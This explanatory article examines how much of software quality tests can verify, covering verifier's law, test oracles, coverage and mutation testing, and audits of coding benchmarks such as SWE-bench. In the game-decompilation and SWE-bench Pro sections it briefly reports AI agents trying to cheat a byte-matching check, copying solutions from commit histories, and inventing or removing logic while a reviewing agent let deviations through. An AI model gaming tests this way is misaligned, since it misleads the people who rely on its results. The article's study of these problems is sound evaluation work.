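# How much of software quality tests and execution can actually verify

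## Why software is called a verifiable domain

In artificial intelligence research, a verifiable domain is a field in which an automatic procedure can decide whether an answer is right. Arithmetic and board games are simple cases. Programming usually counts as another, because a computer can run a program and compare its output with the expected output. This property has made code one of the main materials AI companies use to train language models, and it is a common explanation of why those models improved faster at programming than at most other work. Researchers and engineers disagree about how much of software quality this comparison captures.

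Execution means running a program. A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test of a discount function might supply a price of 100 and a discount of 20 percent, and fail unless the function returns 80. A project's tests make up its test suite. People who grade code in examinations or in benchmarks for AI models often include some hidden tests, which the code's author can't see. On a shared project, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which other people review before anyone merges it into the main code. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it make many attempts and adjusting it towards those that earned a higher score, called the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check computes the score, and for code that check is commonly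 whether the tests pass. Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, described RLVR as "the de facto new major stage" in training language models that year.

### Verifier's law

The best-known statement of the claim comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He observes that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, take far longer to do than to check. Others take longer to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Wei gives examples of code that is quick to check and code that is slow to check. Writing the software behind a site like Instagram takes a team many years, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Reading someone else's data-processing program closely enough to be sure it is correct, however, can take as long as writing a new one. Tests make checking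 faster. Someone must first write test cases with ample coverage, but a machine can then check any number of solutions in moments, which is how the programming-exercise site LeetCode grades its users.

Wei concludes from this that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law and breaks verifiability into five conditions.

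1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

The list is based on how neural networks are trained. A network learns through a long series of small adjustments, and it learns most when there are many of them and each carries a lot of information.

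In *Verifiability*, Karpathy reaches a similar conclusion from the history of computing. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could specify the job as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, people set an objective and training searches for a program that meets it, so the best predictor becomes whether a model can practise the task. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process scores each attempt).

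Running tests meets all three of those conditions almost by construction. A training system can restore a code base by copying files, run many copies in parallel, and read a pass or fail from each. This also satisfies Wei's conditions of speed and scale, though a large project's full test suite can take much longer than a few seconds. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples produces a continuous reward, which a single result does not provide. Counting partial successes within a single problem has a similar effect. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task in which models had to reproduce an experiment. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5 when judged simply as right or wrong, but counting how many of 14 requirements each attempt met showed improvement from GPT-3.5 onward.

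Software less clearly meets the conditions of objective truth and low noise. Everyone can agree that a test passed, but agreeing on what a good solution is is much easier for a function that sorts a list than for a hospital scheduling system. Noise depends on who wrote the tests and which inputs they thought of, since a single test checks only the input it uses. Karpathy's list has no equivalent of either condition. It requires an automatic reward but doesn't specify how accurate the reward must be.

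As evidence for the law, Wei observes that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that models have solved most proposed benchmarks. He also says that a benchmark failing those conditions would struggle to become popular. That weakens the inference, because it leaves few well-known, hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

Karpathy has since added other causes. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an account of a talk that he had a language model write and then posted himself, gives a rough formula:

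capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

His example is chess. GPT-4 improved at it without a matching rise in general intelligence, perhaps because its training data contained much more chess. Programming scores high on all four factors, so its rapid progress alone cannot show how much verifiability contributed.

Tests are useful to AI systems outside training too. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, described a March 2026 pull request by Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, to Liquid, a tool Lütke created in 2005 for generating web pages. A coding agent tried around 120 changes, and a script scored them by running the test suite and a speed benchmark. The pull request made parsing and rendering 53 percent faster on the benchmarks, in a code base that hundreds of contributors had been tuning for twenty years. Willison thinks none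 of this would have been possible without the project's 974 unit tests. The benchmark measured speed and the tests checked that existing behaviour still worked, but neither measured how easily the next programmer could read the faster code.

### The case against

That gap is close to the centre of Michael Timbs's objection in *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain*. He accepts that people can check software extremely well, with compilers, tests and even proofs. But he uses "verifying" more broadly, to mean establishing that they built the right system for the real world and that it will stay right as the world changes. His example is a product manager's request that users should be able to save their work. An engineer then has to decide whether a save is all-or-nothing, what happens offline, how long the program keeps retrying, and what it does when two versions conflict. Somebody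 has to make those decisions before a test can record them.

Karpathy presents specification and verification as two routes to automation, the older for hand-written programs and the newer for trained networks. Timbs argues that the second still requires the first, because someone must choose which properties count as correct before anyone can verify a system. Writing those properties down completely enough to leave no choices open would amount to doing the hard part of the engineering. He adds that, in practice, engineers learn much of the specification while building.

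His second argument is that passing tests doesn't distinguish a good fix from a shortcut. One engineer might fix a bug by finding its root cause and simplifying the code, while another adds a special case for the one user account that triggered it. Both patches may pass, and a reward computed from the tests would then be the same for both, so training on that reward doesn't discourage the shortcut.

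Timbs concludes that reinforcement learning works where the environment is well defined, the objective is unambiguous and the reward corresponds to "better", and that software engineering meets none of these conditions. This is plainly too strong for LeetCode exercises, but more plausible for a system that people will use and change for years. Timbs and Wei disagree partly because they have different kinds of code in mind. Timbs offers arguments and examples but no measurements. His doubts about what AI agents can do also fit poorly with Karpathy's remark of February 2026, quoted by Willison, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", but the distinction between checking and verifying does not depend on those doubts.

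Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who measure AI progress, raise a related objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they describe "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". The passage is about whether AI can automate AI research and does not mention software quality. Their first evidence is an experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran on two unpublished papers. They gave an AI agent each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing power for experiments, then had the original authors review the result as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other failings, the agents had dismissed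 promising hypotheses of their own after trials on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A rerun of one paper with a different model and different supporting software produced nearly all the same failures, which strengthens the result. But one round of trials cannot show that the gap is growing. The agents sent their drafts for AI review dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and received many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made. They mostly responded by adding caveats, so the lack of a verdict on their work does not fully explain the failures. Writing and running the code was the part that went well, so the result supports doubts about programming only to the extent that programming also involves choosing an approach and knowing when to abandon it.

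### The qualities at stake

In Wei's list, low noise means that a verdict correlates with the quality of a solution. Engineers have a standard vocabulary for that quality in the international standard ISO/IEC 25010. Its current edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides software product quality into nine characteristics. The table paraphrases them, and the last five paraphrases draw on the short descriptions in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, an online guide to the model.

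| Characteristic | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Providing functions that meet users' stated and implied needs |
| Performance efficiency | Working within set times and without wasting resources |
| Compatibility | Exchanging information with other products and sharing an environment with them |
| Interaction capability | Letting the intended users complete their tasks through the interface |
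| Reliability | Performing its functions under given conditions for a given period |
| Security | Protecting data so that people and other systems have only the access appropriate to them |
| Maintainability | How effectively and efficiently maintainers can modify it |
| Flexibility | Adapting to different or changing hardware, software and uses |
| Safety | Avoiding harm to people, businesses, property and the environment |

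Safety is new in this edition. ISO/IEC divides functional suitability into completeness, correctness and appropriateness. An ordinary unit test most directly checks correctness, the capability to provide accurate results, which is one part of one of the nine characteristics. This count slightly understates how much of software quality tests can verify, because a program that returns wrong results is seldom worth having, however secure it is, and because tests can also measure some of the other characteristics, as the speed benchmark did for Liquid.

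"Implied needs" are what users require but never wrote down. They lead to the distinction engineers draw between verification, which establishes that software is built as specified, and validation, which establishes that it is the right thing to have built for its users. Karpathy gives a small example from MenuGen, his app for illustrating restaurant menus. The coding agent matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, but a person can pay with one address and log in with another. If the specification had called for matching by email, the code would have passed verification and failed validation.

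AI researchers use "verify" more loosely than this, and some of the disagreement about code is about what the word means. Timbs uses "verifying" to mean largely what engineers call validation, and his "checking" includes most of what they call verification. In Wei's example, the layperson who tries out Instagram is doing a rough validation, which reveals little about qualities such as security or maintainability.

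### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "code is verifiable" runs together three claims, and accepting the first commits nobody to the other two.

One claim is that a machine can score attempts at programming tasks automatically and in bulk, which provides a training signal. For the signal to be useful, passing attempts only need to be better than failing ones often enough for training to make progress. Wei and Karpathy both say such a signal exists, and Timbs concedes much of this by granting that software is easy to check.

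Another claim is that code that passes its tests is good code. This claim is about the individual program, and it is the one that matters to a maintainer, who has to decide whether to merge a pull request and looks after the code afterwards. It can hold more strongly for some qualities than for others, so a pass might be strong evidence that the code is correct but almost no evidence that it is maintainable.

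The last claim is that a model trained on the signal becomes good at software as a whole, including the parts that no test scored. This could be true even if the second claim is false, since practice on tested exercises might also teach a model to write secure and readable code. But training might improve only what the tests measure, however accurate they are. Karpathy acknowledges that ability at tasks that can't be verified has to come from generalization, "fingers crossed", or from weaker means such as imitation. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives a sceptical answer to the parallel question about AI research. It predicts faster progress on narrow, checkable tasks such as efficiency, but expresses doubt that this will add up to AI that broadly automates AI research.

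## What a passing test establishes

In a software test, the tester chooses an input, runs the code on it, observes the result, and uses an oracle to decide whether that result is correct. An oracle is any means of making that decision. Its forms include tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of requirements, according to a 1981 description by the computer scientist William Howden, quoted on the software-testing site DevelopSense.

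A short function shows what each step leaves out. It moves money from one bank account to another if the first account holds enough:

```python
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    if source.balance >= amount:
        source.balance -= amount
        target.balance += amount
```

Suppose the source account starts with 100 and the target account with 50. Three tests call the function and compare both balances with figures a person worked out beforehand.

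| Amount | Expected source balance | Expected target balance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 150 |
| 101 | 100 | 50 |

The function passes all three tests, which sensibly cover an ordinary transfer, one that empties the account, and one that exceeds the balance by a single unit. But none of them uses a negative amount. If the amount is −40, the function checks that 100 is at least −40 and proceeds. Subtracting −40 raises the source to 140, and adding −40 lowers the target to 10. Anyone who can call this function can take money out of somebody else's account. They can even push it below zero, because the function never checks the target's balance.

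The tester missed this at the first step by choosing only three inputs. The other steps have gaps too. The code ran once per test, on one machine, while nothing else was using the accounts. The tests checked only two balances, so a version that took a minute to finish or copied account numbers into a public file would also pass. The expected figures depend on someone's decision about what the function should do. The third test passes only if the function silently does nothing when a transfer is too large. If the bank wanted an error instead, this test would pass the wrong behaviour and fail a corrected function that raised one.

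A pass therefore establishes that in one run, on one input, the part of the result that the test observed agreed with the oracle. Anything more is an inference, though often a good one. The same lines of code handle 30 and 31, so it would be surprising if one worked and the other didn't. Testing works as well as it does because programs treat large groups of inputs alike. Negative amounts are another such group, and a single test from it would have exposed the fault.

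### Checking properties instead of examples

A tester can also check a property, a statement that should hold on every run, using inputs for which nobody has worked out the correct output. An obvious property for a bank transfer is that the total balance stays the same. The faulty transfer satisfies this property because the two accounts held 150 in total before it and hold 140 and 10 after it. Checking another property, that the source account never gains money, exposes the fault.

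These two properties describe a transfer poorly, because a function that does nothing satisfies both. The tester also needs a check that fails unless the money moves, such as the first of the three original tests.

Property-based testing automates this approach. The tester writes the property and a generator of random inputs, and a tool runs the code on hundreds or thousands of them. When the property fails, many of these tools search for a simpler failing input, which here might be two empty accounts and an amount of −1. But the generator matters as much as the property. A programmer who thinks of amounts as positive numbers may write a generator that produces only positive numbers, and then even the right property will hold in every trial and the tests will miss the bug.

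### Why nobody tests everything

Even four lines of code can have too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to choose some. Suppose the target's balance stays fixed, and the source's balance and the amount are both 64-bit integers, a common size for whole numbers in a computer. Each can take 2^64 values, so there are 2^128 combinations, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, running them all would take about 10^22 years. If the target's balance also varied, it would take about 10^41 years.

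The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said at a 1969 conference on software engineering, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." A failing test proves that the code or the test is wrong, but no practical number of passing tests proves that a function like `transfer` is right on the inputs nobody tried.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, addresses a different question, though people sometimes cite it to support this. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as returning 0 on every input, rather than properties of its text. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program has it.

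The theorem therefore rules out a universal checker, but not a proof that a particular program is correct, or a checker that answers for many programs and returns "unknown" for the rest. It also assumes an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The `transfer` function has no loops and, with 64-bit numbers, finitely many inputs, so it can in principle be checked completely. Running every input would take too long, but a proof can cover them all without running any. The theorem doesn't limit individual tests either, since anyone can find out whether a program returns 80 on a given input within one second by running it for one second.

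### Where the right answer comes from

Computers can generate test inputs easily, so judging the outputs is often the harder part. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues survey the problem of distinguishing correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. They describe it as a bottleneck in test automation. Without an automated oracle, meaning a procedure that makes this distinction, a person has to check each result.

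Sometimes even a person can't tell whether a program's output is correct. Elaine Weyuker, in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right output is too difficult in practice. Her examples include programs written to find an answer nobody knew, as with many scientific simulations, and programs that produce more output than anyone could check.

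Engineers have several partial substitutes for a person who knows the answer. The table applies five kinds of oracle to the transfer function.

| Oracle | Use on `transfer` | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected values | After moving 30 from 100, the source holds 70 | Faults on every input without a worked answer |
| Reference program | The bank's old system produces the same balances | Faults that both programs share |
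| General property | The total is unchanged | Any fault that preserves the total, such as the one with negative amounts |
| Relation between runs | Moving 10 and then 20 gives the same result as moving 30, if the balance covers it | Faults that are consistent from run to run |
| Crash | The program doesn't stop with an error | Every wrong answer that leaves the program running |

Expected values are the most specific of these, but someone has to produce each one. The other four can check results for any number of generated inputs, but each has a different drawback.

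Differential testing runs a program and a reference program on the same inputs and compares their outputs. A disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong or that the specification permits both answers, and the tester can notice it without knowing the right answer. But the programs can agree on a wrong answer if their developers made the same mistake, such as forgetting to handle negative amounts.

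Metamorphic testing checks relations between runs. Researchers introduced it in 1998 for cases where nobody can tell whether a single output is correct. A tester may not know how many results a search engine should return for a query, but adding a restriction to the query shouldn't produce more of them. In the transfer example, moving −10 and then −20 has the same effect as moving −30, so the relation in the table holds even though all three transfers are thefts.

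Checking for crashes takes the least preparation, since almost no program should crash, and fuzzing relies heavily on it. It also gives the weakest evidence about a program that keeps running, because a program can be wrong without crashing, as the faulty transfer is.

These oracles work well together, but someone still has to choose the properties and relations. For example, someone had to think of money flowing the wrong way before they could write "the source never gains".

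### Measuring the tests

No test suite checks everything, so engineers usually judge how thorough a suite is by its coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Statement coverage counts the statements that run, while branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions, so an `if` is fully covered once its condition has been both true and false. For some airborne software, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires a stricter form, in which tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

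The three transfer tests reach 100 percent statement and branch coverage. The fault is a missing check, and a coverage tool can't mark a line as unexecuted if nobody wrote it.

Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every copy. A mutant is "killed" if any test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. For instance, changing `>=` to `>` in the transfer function produces a mutant that cannot empty an account. The test with an amount of 100 kills it. Without that test, the mutant would survive, showing the tester that no test checks a transfer of the exact balance.

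The three tests also kill the mutants made by swapping any other operator in the function or deleting any statement, so a tool limited to those changes would give this suite a perfect score. Some tools also replace a number with its absolute value, which removes any minus sign. That change survives when applied to the amount in the comparison, because all three tests use positive amounts, and a tester who investigated why would find the real fault. But investigating survivors takes work, because some mutants behave exactly like the original and no test can kill them. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can identify all such mutants in general.

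Researchers disagree about how well coverage predicts a test suite's ability to find faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and used mutation testing to estimate how many faults each suite could detect. Suites with higher coverage generally detected more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection dropped to low to moderate. Stricter forms of coverage did not predict fault detection any better. According to a summary on Never Work in Theory, a site that reviews software engineering research, most of the predictive value comes from the number of tests.

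That conclusion depends on whether equal-sized suites are the right comparison. A mutation-testing researcher objected to it in *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), noting that the study by Inozemtseva and Holmes had found a strong relation between raw coverage and mutation score. Developers usually raise coverage by adding tests, so fixing the number of tests removes much of the variation they would use. They also typically have one suite and want to know whether it is any good, and rarely choose between suites of equal size. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) examined that situation across many open-source projects and found that statement coverage predicted mutation kills best, ahead of branch coverage and other more elaborate measures.

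Holmes later revisited the question with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020). They argue that test suite size is not a confounding variable, and that experimenters should not manipulate it directly as the earlier work did. Their argument weakens the case for dismissing coverage, but it doesn't make full coverage a sign of correct code. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a test can't expose a fault in a line it never runs.

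The two 2014 studies are also limited because they used mutants, which are small changes to existing code, in place of real faults. The correlations they found may therefore be a poor guide to faults of omission, such as the code missing from the transfer function.

### When the program already exists

The case for calling software verifiable is strongest when a new program is meant to behave like an old one. The old program can then serve as the oracle, quickly supplying the expected output for any input, including inputs that no person has considered. Testers still can't try every input, but they no longer need to work out the expected outputs themselves.

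Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* (2026), a benchmark developed with the AI evaluation organisation METR, sets AI models very long programming tasks. A model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It gets documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program with any arguments and observe the output. The 25 target programs run from the command line and include data tools, interpreters and cryptographic software.

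Epoch AI runs hundreds to thousands of tests on each rebuilt program and counts a task as solved only if every test passes. The program must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. On average, 34 percent of the tests are hidden, so a model can't succeed by memorising a table of answers. Grading happens on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, so a model can't pass off the original as its own work. An agent that Epoch AI explicitly told to cheat found no way to do so in the current setup.

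In the June 2026 results, at least one attempt scored perfectly on 17 of the 25 programs, according to the paper as quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026). The best attempt on four others scored above 99 percent. The models struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56 percent. The developers estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent.

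One of the near-perfect cases was gotree, a set of tools for working with evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an edge case in a rarely used command for date annotations.

The models had probably seen some of the original code in training, because the target programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did seem to have memorised. It concludes that memorisation doesn't dominate the results but may contribute to them.

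These results are impressive, and the checks behind them are far stricter than three hand-written tests. The example tests matter too, because documentation rarely describes everything a program does. ProgramBench, a similar benchmark that Meta released in May 2026, has 200 tasks and gives models the documentation and the runnable program. *ProgramBench Vetted*, Vetto's revised version of that benchmark, reports that the four leading agents in the original paper spent 23 to 34 percent of their actions probing the program to find out how it behaved.

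Using an old program as the oracle also means accepting its mistakes. If MirrorCode used `transfer` as the program to copy, a correct copy would have to take money from the target account whenever the amount was negative, and a version that rejected negative amounts would fail any test that included one.

### Rebuilding games

Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games often use an even stricter check. Companies usually sell only the machine code that a compiler produces from programmers' source code, and decompilation works backwards from it to usable source code. In matching decompilation, the new source must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original, using the original compiler and settings. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that an AI agent can repeat this pass-or-fail check for hours without a person grading its work.

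A byte-for-byte match is stronger evidence than any number of ordinary tests. Identical machine code behaves identically on every input under the same conditions, so one comparison covers every case a tester would otherwise have to sample. The check is also stricter than necessary, because different machine code can do the same thing.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes one such project before it had a check like this. Heumann and others set AI agents to reconstruct a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware identified as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009). During the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it, and they got through about 80 percent of the game. The reconstruction started, displayed its main menu and loaded maps, and its code was very readable.

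Much of the code was also wrong. The agents had invented some logic, removed other logic that they considered unnecessary, and replaced simple memory reads with table lookups that were orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent let many deviations through, partly because it accepted the explanations in the other agents' comments instead of comparing the code with the original. Heumann attributes this to the team never having properly defined "correctness". The game started and loaded maps, which is a test of sorts, but that oracle is little better than checking for crashes.

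The team then added an automatic byte-for-byte comparison. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents tried to cheat it at first. By October 2026, the reconstruction contained 99 percent of the game's functions, and 83 percent matched the original exactly. Heumann described the game as fully playable. The functions that don't match may still behave correctly, but this comparison can't establish whether they do.

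Agents have made this kind of work so fast that decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists tracked their progress, announced on October 15, 2026 that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator as saying that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. TechSpot adds that many recent successes build on five or six years of volunteers' work, with AI completing the last part, so the fast finishes make the agents' own contribution look larger than it was.

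The check also had drawbacks. Heumann's team originally wanted to fix bugs and security problems and make the game run on other systems, but with those goals the reviewing agent couldn't easily tell a mistake from an intended improvement. The team therefore postponed modernisation and portability and concentrated on reproducing the original behaviour. The administrator of decomp.dev complained that tracking the percentage of completed code had turned into "a hollow numbers game", and that people were rushing out barely working versions of games that others were still carefully reconstructing.

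Matching bytes also doesn't show whether the source code is clear or natural. Compilation normally discards comments and the names of local variables, so a clear version and an obscure one can produce the same machine code. Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games with AI agents and whose work Willison (2025) quotes in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, wants a good match to look like simple, natural code that a developer of that era might plausibly have written.

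## How often tests misjudge code

A test suite can misjudge code in two ways. In a false acceptance, incorrect code passes, as the faulty `transfer` function did. In a false rejection, correct code fails, as a corrected `transfer` would if a test still expected the old behaviour.

The probability that code is correct if it passes depends on how often the suite rejects correct code, how often it accepts incorrect code, and how much of the submitted code is correct. Suppose a suite accepts 95 percent of correct solutions and 20 percent of incorrect ones. A strong programmer and a weak one each submit 100 solutions.

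| | Strong programmer | Weak programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions submitted | 60 | 20 |
| Right solutions that pass | 57 | 19 |
| Wrong solutions that pass | 8 | 16 |
| All solutions that pass | 65 | 35 |
| Share of passing solutions that are right | 88% | 54% |

Both programmers face the same tests, but a pass from the weak one is little better than a coin flip, because the suite has more wrong solutions to let through. If p is the share of submissions that are right, a the share of right ones that pass and f the share of wrong ones that pass, then:

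share of passing solutions that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

On a task so hard that only one submission in 100 is right, about 5 percent of the solutions that pass the same suite would be right. The suite also inflates the weak programmer's score by 15 points and the strong one's by only 5, so the gap between them looks smaller than it is.

For someone deciding whether to trust code that passed, false acceptances matter more than false rejections. Halving false acceptances would raise the share of the weak programmer's passing code that is correct from 54 percent to 70, while eliminating every false rejection would raise it only to 56. False rejections limit the score an honest programmer can reach and reward anyone who can guess what the tests require.

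### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the evidence on tests' real error rates comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or change request) that a developer has already resolved with a pull request. An AI model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It must then write a patch, a set of edits to resolve the issue, without seeing the tests that will be used to check it.

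A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in two groups of the project's own tests. The "fail to pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the patch resolves the issue. The "pass to pass" tests passed both before and after the fix, so they should show whether the patch breaks anything else.

This method's weakness is that developers wrote the tests to check their own patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue describes a function that ignores a setting called `copy`, but to pass the test, the code must warn that the setting is obsolete. The warning must also match the exact wording that the developers settled on in a pull request discussion, which a model can't access.

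OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They flagged 61.1 percent of the tasks for tests that might fail valid solutions and 38.3 percent for vague descriptions. In all, the screening removed 68.3 percent, which OpenAI thought was probably too many. It published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies quoted scores on it in most of their major launches.

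The screeners mainly judged whether the description was clear and whether the tests would fail valid solutions. They could use a free-form comment to mention tests that were easy to fool, but the process was designed to catch false rejections and did little about false acceptances.

### OpenAI's two audits

It didn't catch all the false rejections either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

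In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. OpenAI called these tests narrow. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a solution that calls the function anything else crashes before any test runs. Another 18.8 percent had what OpenAI called wide tests, which check behaviour that the description leaves out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy came from a pull request that fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three even though the description covers only one. Another 5.1 percent of tasks had miscellaneous problems.

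The 59.4 percent figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common. About 82 tasks were flawed, which is 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, but the audit did not cover the other 362.

Some models passed unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Its code may well have been right, but it passed partly because the model had seen Django's later history in training.

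OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and cover several programming languages. On its public set of 731 tasks, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited that benchmark as well and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

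It sorts the flaws into four categories, renaming two from the earlier audit. They differ in the mistake they usually cause.

| Flaw | Usual mistake |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, formerly "narrow" | Right code fails |
| Underspecified description, formerly "wide" tests | Right code fails |
| Misleading description | Right code fails |
| Low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature | Wrong code passes |

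The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project. The task description specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the description would fail.

The reviewers disagreed most about low coverage. The engineers chose it as the main problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1 percent. Both figures could be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which leave out wrong patches that passed the tests.

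*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on LessWrong the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, found lenient tests more readily. It examined 100 random tasks with Claude's help and lists tests that barely check the required behaviour among the most common problems. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the project's developers had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of", and their tests expected the wrong result, so they reject correct code and accept incorrect code. The audit relies on a model's reading of each task, so its examples are more useful than its ranking of the problems.

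If 27.4 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, the model with the best score, 80.3 percent, must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7 percent of the benchmark. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and copying could each explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored record of past changes. Outsiders can't recalculate scores with the broken tasks excluded because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task.

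*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined tests that depend on a name or file path that the task description neither states nor allows anyone to infer. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of work, 25 stages had at least one such test. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed some scores but left the ranking of models largely intact. In four other benchmarks, the problem affected a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions were release notes or AI-written summaries, and almost none where someone had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests. This kind of false rejection is therefore largely avoidable if tasks are screened or written in this way.

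### Grading old solutions again

Researchers look for false acceptances by running solutions that already passed against more tests. The best-known early example is EvalPlus, from 2023. It gave HumanEval, a then widely used set of short programming exercises, about 80 times as many tests and showed that the original tests were insufficient.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, did the same for SWE-bench. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran them on both the human fix and the AI patch, and looked for differences in the results. Two of the researchers then judged manually whether the original tests were inadequate. One task is to make a function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test covers only the case where both have missing data. A patch that raised an error when only x had missing data passed that test and failed the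 new one.

One study found 36 SWE-bench tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct, 169 of them on SWE-bench Verified. Some errors came from the parser that SWE-bench uses to read test results from a text log, which garbled the names of tests whose output ran over several lines. Fixing the parser exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified.

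Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found a third cause, which is that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They ran every existing test file in the project on patches from three AI tools, and 7.8 percent of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed.

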